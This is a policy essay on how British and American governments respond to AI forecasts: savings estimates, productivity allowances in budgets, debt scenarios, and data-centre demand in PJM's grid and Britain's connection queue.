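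The institute's letter said "We believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Burnham read this passage to the committee, including the caveat. The quotation his office prepared for the press does not include the caveat, and says that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Self's headline then mentioned the tipping point.

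Earlier that day Liz Kendall, the technology secretary under Starmer, had published *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026). She argued that Britain would succeed with AI only if it was a top priority for government, and wrote that "This has not been the case so far". She wanted AI to feature throughout the ten-year plan and the next spending review, a named AI minister in every department, and a target for the state to buy more British AI. She warned against waiting until the G20 summit in November 2027 to make progress on safety.

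| Who, and when | What may happen | How sure | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 29 November | AI advances faster than people can oversee it | "highly uncertain" | no date |
| Kendall, 30 November | AI that improves itself, and superintelligence | some experts "believe" it | "the next few years if not before" |
| Burnham to MPs, 30 November | AI builds better AI without people | reads out the institute's caveat | no date, but "a lot closer" |
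| Prime Minister's Office, press quotation, 30 November | "a dangerous tipping point" | no caveat | no date, but "approaching" |

Only Kendall's version has a date, and she attributed it to unnamed experts without saying how many others disagree. She wrote that the path of AI was uncertain, but also that the next decade "*will* be the age of AI" and that there was "no escaping this fact". A civil servant who put only the second remark into the ten-year plan would drop the qualification, as happened with the £47 billion estimate.

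Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and an urgent review of every department's cyber defences. That evening he followed up his evidence in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). On 4 December, the *Guardian* reported on moves to add AI to the ten-year plan, which was due before Christmas.

### How late the government was

The ten-year plan is the clearest evidence that Burnham's government reacted late. He promised the plan in July, but AI became a pressing subject for it only a few weeks before publication. His office said frontier AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", but company leaders and the *AI 2027* scenario had, if anything, expected faster progress. A government that had read these forecasts would have known that such rapid progress was possible.

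Other parts of the government, including the people responsible for computer security, had prepared for AI before the people writing the national plan did. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda. The Budget had already put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The DWP had rehearsed for an AI-enabled attack. When the department was attacked, officials took its services offline, regular payments continued, and by Monday they had found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

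It is harder to say whether the November announcements were a response to hype. The institute warned that clear evidence of AI improving itself "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. But the same argument could justify almost any precaution, since a lack of evidence would never count against it. The measures Burnham announced are easier to defend than the argument, because better cyber defences and more testing would be useful even if AI never improves itself without people.

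### Promises that become obligations

In the 1990s, the Dutch researchers Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise about technology can turn into a requirement. This idea is now central to the "sociology of expectations", which studies how predictions about technology lead people to act. First, people say a technology could do something valuable. If enough of them accept this, it becomes a shared goal, and firms and governments feel obliged to work towards it. Those who don't take part then have to explain why.

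Computer chips are the standard example of a prediction that helped make itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later helped found Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade. Chip makers later wrote the expected pace of improvement into shared industry plans, and each company invested enough to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same.

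Von der Leyen's speech fits this theory well. She used the expectation about AI to argue that the European Union was obliged to change how it budgets. The 2025 British plan also fits, since ministers presented the expected gains as something Britain would lose by moving slowly. Kendall's title, *Prepare or decline*, also presents a possibility as an obligation.

But the theory doesn't predict what happened in July 2026. If the promise had bound the British state, a new prime minister should have found it difficult to close the technology department and write a ten-year plan about other things, but Burnham did both within months. Yet in November Kendall wrote as though the government's £500 million fund for British AI companies and its £1.1 billion plan for AI chips were still going ahead. These cases suggest that an accepted promise binds programmes with budgets and staff more tightly than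 it binds a new leader.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation for sudden changes of policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on several years of interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington. He argued that attention to problems, work on proposals, and political changes such as elections and shifts in public mood develop mostly separately. A policy window opens when a crisis or a change of government lets someone connect all three. It usually closes soon afterwards, so a proposal prepared in advance has the best chance.

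The November events match this closely. The attack on the DWP was a problem that everyone could understand. Byrne's committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, and he noted that the prime minister's principles echoed many of the report's. A cyber-security bill was already going through Parliament. Politically, Burnham had to finish a ten-year plan and set an agenda for the G20 presidency, and Kendall and Byrne both had proposals ready when he needed them.

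The theory can also explain why so little happened in July. Burnham had just taken office, so political conditions were favourable, and commentators were offering him AI policies. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) was already describing an opportunity that month. On Kingdon's account, the missing part was a problem urgent enough to compete with social care and the cost of living.

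Explanations like this are easy to construct afterwards, since any policy that passes must have had some window, so later events are a better test. If Kingdon is right, proposals that don't get money or legislation while people remember the attack will probably stall. If the promise creates the obligation, work on AI should continue at much the same pace after the attack has left the news. The next spending review will give some evidence of which is right.

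Kingdon observed that people often have a favourite solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to, a pattern that the sociology of expectations misses. In Brussels, von der Leyen wanted a more flexible budget, and the AI forecast gave her a striking reason for one, so she had little need to know whether the right date was 2026 or 2030.

### Voters who think AI is moving too fast

Public enthusiasm does little to explain why politicians give early dates for AI's transformation of society. In a poll of registered American voters cited in The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, 60% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30% thought the pace was right, and 6% thought it was too slow. Yet Rachel Reeves, then the British chancellor, said she wanted Britain to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7, while admitting that there would be "bumps in the road".

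The poll was limited to one country and to questions about the use of AI, so it doesn't show what Europeans as a whole think or which forecasts people believe. But its result fits the 2024 Ipsos poll, in which only a minority expected AI to boost the economy. Politicians who promise rapid change are more likely to be responding to weak economic growth and to companies that offer a way out of it.

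People can support AI and still want it adopted more slowly. The Irish Times describes a paper by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, who compares two economies that end up with the same AI. In one, firms adopt it at a pace the labour market can absorb, while in the other, workers lose jobs faster than they can find new ones, and some of the damage is permanent. If 100,000 clerical jobs disappear over 20 years, retirement may account for most of the reduction, but if they disappear over three years, most of the clerks would need other work.

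Public worry can also encourage early dates for dangers. Voters will be doubtful if a minister says that AI will make everyone richer by 2029, but a minister who says that it may become uncontrollable by then is telling worried voters that their fears are justified. Burnham gave a warning like this in November, although he also talked about the benefits for health research and productivity.

Voters may hold these views without caring much about AI policy. In *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, Coleman (2026) doubted in July that people in Burnham's constituency were "losing sleep" over access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions affected people much more directly, because claimants could not update their details or make new claims online.

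## Budgets that count on AI savings and growth

A government can budget on the assumption that AI will make public services cheaper to run, or that it will bring in more tax by making the economy grow faster. British ministers made a well-known claim about cheaper services in January 2025, the same month as their AI plan.

### Where Britain's £45 billion came from

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reviewed the technology used across the public sector. Its *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that "full potential digitisation" could bring savings and productivity benefits of over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. When Kyle (2025) presented the review to Parliament, he said that failing to adopt technology "costs the taxpayer £45 billion a year", which made savings that might be possible one day sound like money taxpayers were already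 losing. He also called the sum a "£45bn jackpot", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*.

The estimate developed from earlier work by the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office. In 2023 its analysts classed almost a third of civil service tasks as routine and concluded that machines could do them. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, pointed out in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that the analysts had not examined whether these gains were feasible or what they would cost.

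In April 2025 Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, explained the "over £45 billion" figure in a letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Computer Weekly reports that £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving transactions to cheaper online channels, and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error, for a total of £46 billion.

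Clark's letter described the £36 billion as a cautious figure and gave an upper bound of £72 billion, which would raise the total to £82 billion. If public spending is about £1.16 trillion, £46 billion is 4% of it and £82 billion is 7%, which is probably where the review's range came from. The £45 billion was therefore close to the bottom of the range. But by June 2025, five months later, Clark (2025), in *Digital Technology*, was presenting it to Parliament as a maximum, with benefits of "up to £45 billion", although no change in the analysis had been published.

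### From routine tasks to money saved

The letter also said that using AI to streamline services could cut current spending on them by 31%. This looks like the 2023 figure of "almost a third" of tasks, applied to spending. If so, the same share of tasks may not equal the same share of spending, because routine work is concentrated among the lowest-paid staff. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports official figures that the news outlet POLITICO obtained through freedom of information requests. In these figures, 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, is classed as routine, compared with 48% for executive officers, who rank above them.

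Suppose an office has 100 junior staff on £25,000, whose work is 62% routine, and 20 senior staff on £75,000, whose work is 10% routine. About 53% of the office's work is routine, but that work accounts for only about 43% of the pay bill. An estimate that ignored the difference in pay would overstate the saving by about a quarter. The government has not published enough of its method to show whether it allowed for that difference.

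The analysts then scaled the result up to the whole public sector. DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer to the House of Lords, says they started from the civil service, while Clark's letter says the original analysis also covered the NHS and the police. Either way, they applied a share of routine tasks measured mostly in offices to schools and councils. That share may be too high there, because much of the work is teaching children or caring for people.

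Nobody outside government can tell how much of the £45 billion depends on AI. The largest part, the £36 billion, combines automation with simpler procedures, and Clark's letter gave no separate figure for AI. This matters for budgeting because a council can save money by dropping an unnecessary form whether or not AI improves, but if it plans to have AI read the form, it saves nothing until the system works. Richard Pope, who helped set up the government's website GOV.UK, told MPs that a new planning system had saved council officers a lot of time through good design, and that he didn't think it contained any AI.

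Some of the benefits would also not free up money. In a second answer to the Lords, in May 2025, DSIT said the estimate included both "cash-releasing" benefits and others. If ten caseworkers each save an hour of an eight-hour day, the team gains time worth one and a quarter salaries. The department can spend that money on something else only if it cuts a post. If it keeps all ten, claimants may benefit from faster decisions, but the department has no extra money to spend. DSIT had said in April that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits should be cashable, without giving a percentage.

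The £45 billion is also a gross figure, since it leaves out the investment needed to achieve it. DSIT told the Lords that this investment would be "substantial" and that officials were still working out the amount. The review put public-sector spending on technology at £26 billion in 2023, about 30% below comparable organisations. As a rough guide, closing that gap would cost about £11 billion a year, or nearly a quarter of the promised benefits, although nobody has shown that this is the amount needed.

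Finally, Clark's letter said that the estimate had no "specific timeframe for realisation" and that the government expected the savings "over the long term". This means that a lack of savings by 2035, for example, would not show that the estimate was wrong.

### Why the Treasury left it out

The Treasury did not include the £45 billion in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for the following years. When an MP asked why, Jones (2025), then the minister in charge of public spending, replied in *Public Sector* that the figure was a "long-term estimate of the potential benefits". He pointed to a different target, for every department to make savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. Members of the House of Lords had already asked whether the official economic forecast included the £45 billion. Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, replied for the Treasury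 that such judgements were for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the forecasts behind British budgets.

This was sensible accounting, because the estimate had no dates and the Treasury could not assign the savings to any year. The 5% target does have a date, and Jones said departments had agreed delivery plans for it.

But AI savings can still enter budgets through the 5% target. Suppose a department with a £10 billion budget must save £500 million a year and expects AI to save £200 million of that. If the AI system is two years late, the department has to find £400 million elsewhere over those two years, perhaps by leaving posts empty or delaying repairs. The national forecast would show no error, because the Treasury never counted on AI. Services would get worse, and few people would connect that with a forecast about AI.

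### Criticism from MPs and auditors

Laura Gilbert, who had set up the government's own AI team and had seen how officials calculated some of the numbers, gave the most useful assessment of the £45 billion figure. In evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March 2025, transcribed in *Digital centre of government* (2025), she called the method "perfectly good" and the result "a reasonable guess, but of course it is a guess". She said several organisations had reached roughly the same total. Their agreement adds less support if they all began by counting routine tasks.

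Gilbert expected some large savings to come early, from simple automation that doesn't depend on old computer systems. Much of the rest would be a "long tail" of projects that might take a year and a half to save 1%, and would occupy skilled people who could do more valuable work. She wanted the government's target for that parliament to be a list of 15 to 25 specific improvements, each with an evaluated saving, instead of the £45 billion total. She doubted that anyone would ever announce that they had "done the £45 billion", but officials could check progress against such a list.

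She also described a project that failed for reasons unrelated to the technology. The prime minister, the secretary of state and the senior official responsible all wanted a new AI system, and it passed its pilot. But the department's digital team did not want it, and the department never used it. An estimate based on what machines could do would count the full saving from that system.

According to a summary of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), the report named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the £45 billion claim as its example. The other barriers were old systems, dependence on a few suppliers, and reliance on foreign providers. The report found that the government had no detailed, measurable plan, and asked every public body to publish its digital spending each year, a figure needed to work out any net saving.

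The committee's charge of hype is a fair criticism of Kyle's version, because nothing in the analysis showed that taxpayers were losing £45 billion a year. It is a less fair criticism of the review, which said only that the benefits "could be achieved" through full digitisation. The review also reported obstacles, including that only 9% of the government's major technology programmes were rated highly likely to succeed and that half of the government's campaigns to recruit digital staff had failed in 2024.

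Ministers had defended the estimate as a guide to what was possible. In its May 2025 answer, DSIT said the figure was meant to "highlight the value at stake" and that each project would need its own appraisal. Clark's letter promised stronger methods and peer-reviewed research. The government's formal reply to the committee was due by 20 July 2026, the month Burnham took office and closed the department that had produced the estimate.

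The Commons Public Accounts Committee also questioned a government claim that data analysis could save up to about £6 billion a year from fraud and error, the same amount as in Clark's letter. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*, the committee lacked confidence that all public bodies were ready to achieve these savings and found little detail on how or when they would. In autumn 2023, the National Audit Office had found that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. It said that large benefits would probably need changes to working methods and staffing as well as new software. Those figures are now three years old, but in July 2026 Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, still found practice "far patchier" than the rhetoric.

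### What official forecasters allow for AI

Official economic forecasters have been much more cautious than ministers. One example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for the US Congress. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the CBO's latest forecast, published in February 2026, expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. The figure refers to total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital. It covers businesses outside farming, which make up about three-quarters of the American economy.

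The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimates that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period. That upper figure is about half of the 1.5 points a year underlying the British government's £47 billion estimate. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) sets out a central forecast for the British economy together with alternative scenarios, which is reasonable given the uncertainty.

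Politicians' growth targets can be even further from these allowances. In 2024, before he became US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent proposed raising American growth to 3% a year, mainly through deregulation. That is about a percentage point above most official forecasts, and the growth the CBO expects from AI would make up roughly a tenth of the difference. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey forecast 3.5%, but only if AI progressed rapidly.

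One reason for a small allowance is the risk of counting the same growth twice. Dynan and her co-authors cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that American output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. A forecast based on past growth therefore already includes growth from important new inventions. AI may be the next invention that keeps growth at its usual rate, in which case a forecaster should add little or nothing for it.

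Douglas Elmendorf, one of the paper's three economists and director of the CBO from 2009 to 2015, thinks the CBO's allowance is now too low. AI capabilities have advanced rapidly since the CBO published it, which supports his view, but the productivity evidence supports it less because few firms outside programming can yet show large gains. An allowance of 0.2 or 0.3 points would be easy to defend, but no published measurement of the economy establishes what the number should be.

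### Growth that arrives after the fifth year

Small differences in annual growth become large over time. An extra 0.1 points a year makes output about 1% higher after ten years, and an extra 0.8 points makes it about 8% higher. But a budget usually covers about five years, so the timing of the growth can matter more than its eventual rate.

The table below uses an economy of £3 trillion, close to the size of Britain's, and ignores all growth except from AI. It assumes that the government collects 40p in tax from each extra pound of output. In the last row, AI adds nothing to growth in the first two years, 0.2 percentage points in the fifth and 0.8 in the tenth.

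| Extra growth from AI | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Extra tax in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points every year | +0.5% | +1.0% | £6 billion |
| 0.8 points every year | +4.1% | +8.3% | £49 billion |
| Nothing for five years, then 0.8 points a year | 0 | +4.1% | 0 |
| Slow build-up to 0.8 points in year 10 | +0.4% | +3.2% | £5 billion |

The slow build-up is closest to the OBR's description. It gives the chancellor slightly less money in the fifth year than the CBO's small, steady allowance, although it ends with eight times the growth rate. A minister who budgeted for 0.8 points from the first year would expect £49 billion in the fifth year but receive £5 billion.

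Borrowing in advance doesn't remove the problem. If the government borrowed to spend an extra £10 billion a year from the start, after five years it would have added £50 billion to its debt, before interest, and AI would have brought in only a little extra tax. By the tenth year the slow build-up would yield about £39 billion a year, so the borrowing would have paid off. But if the growth came five years later than expected, the government would have borrowed nearly £100 billion by then and would still be waiting for most of the revenue.

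Governments can't freely spend all of the extra tax either. When productivity raises private-sector pay, nurses and teachers expect their pay to keep up, and Britain's state pension normally rises at least as fast as average earnings.

### Four scenarios for American debt

Dynan and colleagues estimated how four scenarios of faster growth would affect the US federal debt over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They presented the scenarios as illustrations and gave no probabilities. Each scenario adds growth beyond what the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) already expects from AI. The CBO projects that the debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% over the same period.

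| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer people in work | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | none | the top fifth | +16% | 126 |
| 3. Jobs go, new jobs appear | 0.5 points | 2% | the top fifth | +16% | about 126 |
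| 4. Capital gains, jobs go for good | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth | +35% | 126 |

In all four scenarios, the debt is still much larger in 30 years than it is today. The first scenario assumes additional growth from AI of five times the CBO's allowance, which removes only about half of the projected rise in debt. Even if Elmendorf is right that the allowance is much too low, the United States would still have to raise taxes or cut spending to stop its debt from growing faster than its economy.

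The improvement in the first scenario is also less secure than it looks, because 30 of the 39 points by which the debt is lower come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Under current law, for example, a pensioner's first benefit reflects wage growth but later increases follow prices, so faster wage growth leaves existing pensioners further behind workers. In the projection, spending on defence, research and transport also shrinks from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

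American politicians have rarely allowed that to happen. Defence spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and most other spending outside the largest benefit programmes has shown no trend for six decades. If Congress kept spending at the share of GDP it would have had without the extra growth, only about nine of the 39 points would remain. Two of those nine come from higher tax revenue, and the rest come from the effect of a larger economy on existing debt, after allowing for higher interest rates.

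Interest rates could also change the result. The CBO assumes they rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If they did not rise at all, debt after 30 years would be lower by a further 12% of GDP. Foreign investment in American AI companies could hold rates down, while heavy borrowing to build data centres and power stations could push them up.

Debt is lower in the second scenario than in the first because richer people pay more tax on each dollar. The federal government collects about $20.60 from an extra $100 of income if it is spread across all households, and about $25.90 if it all goes to the richest fifth. A finance ministry that looked only at the debt would prefer the more unequal outcome, though voters who had gained nothing from AI would probably demand some of the money.

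In the fourth scenario the economy grows much faster than in the second, but the debt ends up the same because all the extra income goes to owners of capital, which is taxed less than wages. The economists estimate the tax rate on capital income at 15%, partly because investors can defer tax on rising share prices and may never pay it if they leave the shares to their heirs. If wages shared in the gains, the debt would fall to 81% of GDP. The difference between how wages and capital are taxed therefore changes the debt by 45% of GDP in that scenario, almost as much as all the growth from AI does.

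### What job losses do to the budget

Job losses appear to do no harm to the budget in the third scenario because it assumes that people who still have jobs work longer or become more skilled. This keeps GDP the same as in the second scenario, even though about three million more Americans are out of work at any time. Dynan and colleagues say that without this offset GDP would be lower and the debt would fall by less. They also leave out the cost of extra benefits for people without work.

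A rough calculation shows why the timing of job losses matters. Workers receive about 60% of national income, so if 2% of them lost their jobs and nothing offset the loss, output would fall by about 1.2%. If productivity growth had raised output by 5% after ten years, the job losses would cancel about a quarter of that gain. If all the jobs were lost in the first two years, when productivity growth had added only about 1%, the economy would then be smaller than without AI.

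Supporting the people affected would be affordable in the long run. Paying $20,000 a year to each of three million people would cost $60 billion, about 0.2% of American GDP. But the government has to pay workers as soon as they become unemployed, while the extra tax revenue from faster growth builds up over many years. A budget that includes the growth but not the job losses will be too optimistic mainly in its early years, which finance ministers have to plan for now.

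The losses can also last. A decade after American telephone companies replaced their operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working. People in that position pay less tax and may need more benefits for years, even if total employment recovers.

The United States has let Trade Adjustment Assistance, its main scheme for displaced workers, lapse, and it does not cover anyone who lost a job after June 2022. The scheme offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It also paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year. The economists suggest restarting a modern version on a small scale, because Congress could expand an existing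 scheme faster than it could create a new one. During the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s, much of the debate about helping workers began only after the damage was entrenched.

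## Power supply, training and schools: commitments that outlast the forecast

Plans for power stations, training and schools take years to carry out, and some bind the planners' successors for decades. A utility might decide in 2027 to build a gas-fired power station because technology companies say their data centres will need the electricity by 2030. If the station takes four years to build, it opens in 2031, and its owner may need 30 years of income to recover the cost. If the data centres are never built, the utility will find out only after it has spent the money.

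Waiting is also risky. A utility that waited until 2030 to see which data centres were built would open the same station in 2034, after four years of shortage.

### From a data-centre plan to an electricity bill

PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington DC. Its region has about 40% of the country's data centres, so its forecasts of AI demand already add to many American households' electricity bills.

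A technology company or property developer first asks a local utility to connect a planned data centre. *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) explains that PJM has no queue of these requests and relies on the utilities to report them. The utilities present their figures each September, and PJM publishes a demand forecast in January. PJM uses the forecast to work out how much generating capacity the region will need in a later year, plus a reserve. It then holds an auction in which power stations offer to be available that year. Electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and generally pass the cost on to their customers.

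In the July 2026 auction, the price was $325 a day for each megawatt (MW), or about $119,000 a year. A 1,000 MW data centre therefore adds about $119 million a year to the capacity bill, whether or not anyone builds it. The extra demand could also raise the price, though not at the moment, because the price has reached a cap that the federal regulator approved. Without the cap, a $10 rise in the daily price would cost buyers about $500 million more a year for the 138,000 MW that the auction bought anyway. Many suppliers also have their own power stations or long contracts, which protect them from the auction price.

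### One data centre, several requests

Developers often ask several utilities for a connection while they are still choosing a site. The Altoona Mirror's *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the extra requests "ghost projects". If a developer who wants one 300 MW data centre asks four utilities, and each reports the request, the figures show 1,200 MW of demand. The developer may be sincere, since nobody knows in advance which utility can connect the data centre first.

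Nobody has a reliable count of duplicate connection requests. RTO Insider cites a former senior director at Google who thought there could be "five to 10 times more" requests than data centres being built. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM and its members have discussed making utilities ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere. That would catch duplicates that customers disclose, but it wouldn't stop two rival developers from both planning for the same customer.

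In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's public advocate for electricity customers, warned PJM about this "land rush". The office wrote in *Large load adjustments for the 2026 load forecast* (2025) that the latest requests were far above earlier ones and that the forecast would cost customers billions of dollars.

### How PJM turned 60 gigawatts into 34

*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes how PJM's analysts reduce the utilities' figures. They count a project as "firm" if the developer has signed a suitable contract, such as a commitment to pay for construction. They usually assume that a data centre will draw 70% of the power requested and take at least three years to reach that level. Until 2030 they generally leave out projects that aren't firm, and from then on they count them at half. Finally, they compare the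 total with national forecasts, because PJM's region can't have more new data centres than the whole country.

Under these rules, a firm request for 300 MW adds 210 MW to the forecast after three years. The same request without a contract adds nothing before 2030 and at most 105 MW later. The 50% discount is a judgement about how many projects will fail. If the former Google director's estimate applied to the projects without contracts, PJM would have to discount them by 80–90% instead.

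The utilities asked PJM to plan for about 60 gigawatts (GW) of large new demand in 2030, mostly from data centres, and PJM accepted 34 GW, according to Modo Energy's *Data centers define PJM's 2046 load forecast*. One gigawatt is about the output of a large power station. Modo Energy also found that data centres account for all the growth in peak demand that PJM expects over the next five years, and that peak demand would fall slightly without them.

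So far PJM can check only its short-range forecasts. Its accuracy report, PJM (2026), indicates that data centres and other large users drew about 8.2 GW at the July 2025 peak, roughly 6% more than the 7.7 GW it had forecast. The forecast was slightly too low, whereas critics had feared an overestimate. But most of those data centres already existed when PJM made the forecast, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the forecast for 2030. Demand from large users would have to quadruple in five years to reach 34 GW.

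In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast for every year up to 2032, partly because of stricter checks on data-centre requests. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Utility Dive, thought the cuts reflected delays rather than weaker demand. A delay still costs money if a power station opens on time but its customers arrive two years later.

### The shortage that shrank by nine-tenths

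PJM failed to buy enough capacity for its whole region in its last two auctions, which had never happened before. In July 2026 it was 6,831 MW short of its requirement for the year starting in June 2028, even though the price was at the cap. Only 525 MW of the capacity it bought came from new power stations or upgrades to existing ones (PJM, 2026).

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, 2026) points out that several years of high prices, which should attract new power stations, had not prevented either shortage. One likely reason is that the July auction gave builders less than two years' notice, which is too short for most large plants. PJM is trying to return to auctions held three years ahead.

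A shortage of this kind raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't make them certain. PJM aims for enough capacity that supply should fall short only once in ten years. It planned an emergency purchase to fill the gap and meant to start accepting offers on 30 September 2026. The day before, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) suspended the plan for five months, mainly because of a dispute over who would pay.

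Within weeks, most of the projected gap had disappeared because utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that Jefferies calculated PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW. PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt per day for up to 15 years. At the maximum price, 15-year contracts would cost about $21 billion for 6,800 MW and about $2 billion for 630 MW. FERC stopped the purchase for a different reason, but its delay may have saved customers a lot of money.

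The delay may also have made a real shortage more likely. The 630 MW figure is the low end of an estimate, and PJM will recalculate the need before the purchase, which it now plans for March 2027. If the utilities have cut their forecasts too far, PJM will have lost five of the few months left before June 2028.

The same uncertainty affects the next regular auction, planned for December 2026. According to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026), state consumer advocates and PJM's own market monitor want PJM to postpone the auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast. They say going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability.

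### Who pays if the data centres do not come

PJM wants the large customers behind the growth in demand to pay for the emergency purchase. Under the plan in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM would divide the cost among areas according to how much large-customer demand grows in each between summer 2026 and the year starting in June 2028. It would bill the electricity suppliers in each area and require them to post financial security. A supplier that left PJM would still owe its share.

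An electricity supplier could spread the charge over all its customers, including households, unless its own contracts or state rules make data centres pay. Households in the areas with the most data centres would then pay the most. A 15-year contract that starts in 2028 would run until 2043, so if a data centre closed in 2033, somebody else would have to cover the remaining ten years of payments unless the data centre's contract with the supplier did.

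PJM also sought permission to cut supply during grid stress to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

### Britain's queue

Data centre plans in Britain are much more speculative, and much less is being built. Between November 2024 and June 2025, contracted demand from electricity users waiting for a grid connection rose from 41 GW to 125 GW. *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, attributes about 73 GW of this to some 315 data centres. Great Britain's peak electricity demand in 2025 was 45 GW.

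| | PJM region | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in use | about 8 GW (July 2025) | about 2 GW (November 2026) |
| Forecast or target for 2030 | 34 GW (PJM's forecast) | 6 GW (government's ambition) |
| Requested | about 60 GW by 2030 | 73 GW by 2039 |
| Peak demand from all users | 160 GW | 45 GW |

British developers have asked for more than 30 times the data centre capacity now in use, against about seven times in PJM's region. The requests aren't fully comparable, because American utilities filter some of theirs before PJM sees them. The PJM figures also include a small amount of other large demand. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) provides the British figure for data centres in use, and the end date of 2039 comes from the national system operator, NESO.

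Ofgem estimates that building everything in the British queue would cost about £693 billion, or 23% of a year's GDP. Some of the proposed projects are serious. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power* says NESO found 71 data centres, with about 20 GW of demand between them, whose developers reported a financial commitment and a final decision to invest. That demand alone is more than three times the government's ambition for 2030.

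Developers have good reasons to request connections they may never use. Land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a place on the grid, and Ofgem says joining the queue costs very little. A developer could spend £100,000 on each of ten applications, sell one site at a profit of £5 million and abandon the rest. Between May 2024 and August 2025, owners of at least 9 GW of planned battery projects switched their connection requests to data centres.

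Network companies use the queue to decide what to build, so false requests can lead them to build in the wrong places. False requests also delay real projects further back in the queue. Official figures can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ofgem announced that data centres made up at least 80 GW of the queue, then told The Stack that this was a mistake and 73 GW was the best estimate.

### A deposit for a place in the queue

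Ofgem has proposed that developers pay a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt for data centres of 40 MW or more. They would get it back when the data centre connects and lose it if the project fails. For a 100 MW project, the deposit would be about £24 million to £71 million. Developers would also have to show at set stages that they have a credible customer, the money and the main electrical equipment. Ofgem planned to decide on the details later in 2026.

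Ofgem also cites much smaller charges elsewhere, including $50,000 a megawatt in Texas, about $70,000 at a utility in Georgia and €40,000 in Spain. It warns that the comparisons are imperfect because the rules differ and the American charges are recent.

A high deposit could drive away genuine projects as well as speculative ones. Ofgem modelled the effect on a hypothetical 100 MW data centre with a return of 14.7% a year, assuming the developer pays the deposit in cash. The lowest deposit reduced the return to 14.5% if the data centre connected in 2029, and the highest reduced it to 13.0% if it connected in 2035. Genuine developers with the longest waits would therefore lose the most, although they might connect sooner if speculative projects left the queue.

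The deposit makes developers who expect huge demand for AI by 2030 risk money on that forecast, whereas AI executives rarely accept a penalty if their forecasts prove late. Developers who only want to sell the land will probably withdraw. But the deposit is refunded on connection, so it gives no protection if a data centre later closes early or uses only half its power. Other customers would still have to pay for the unused network capacity.

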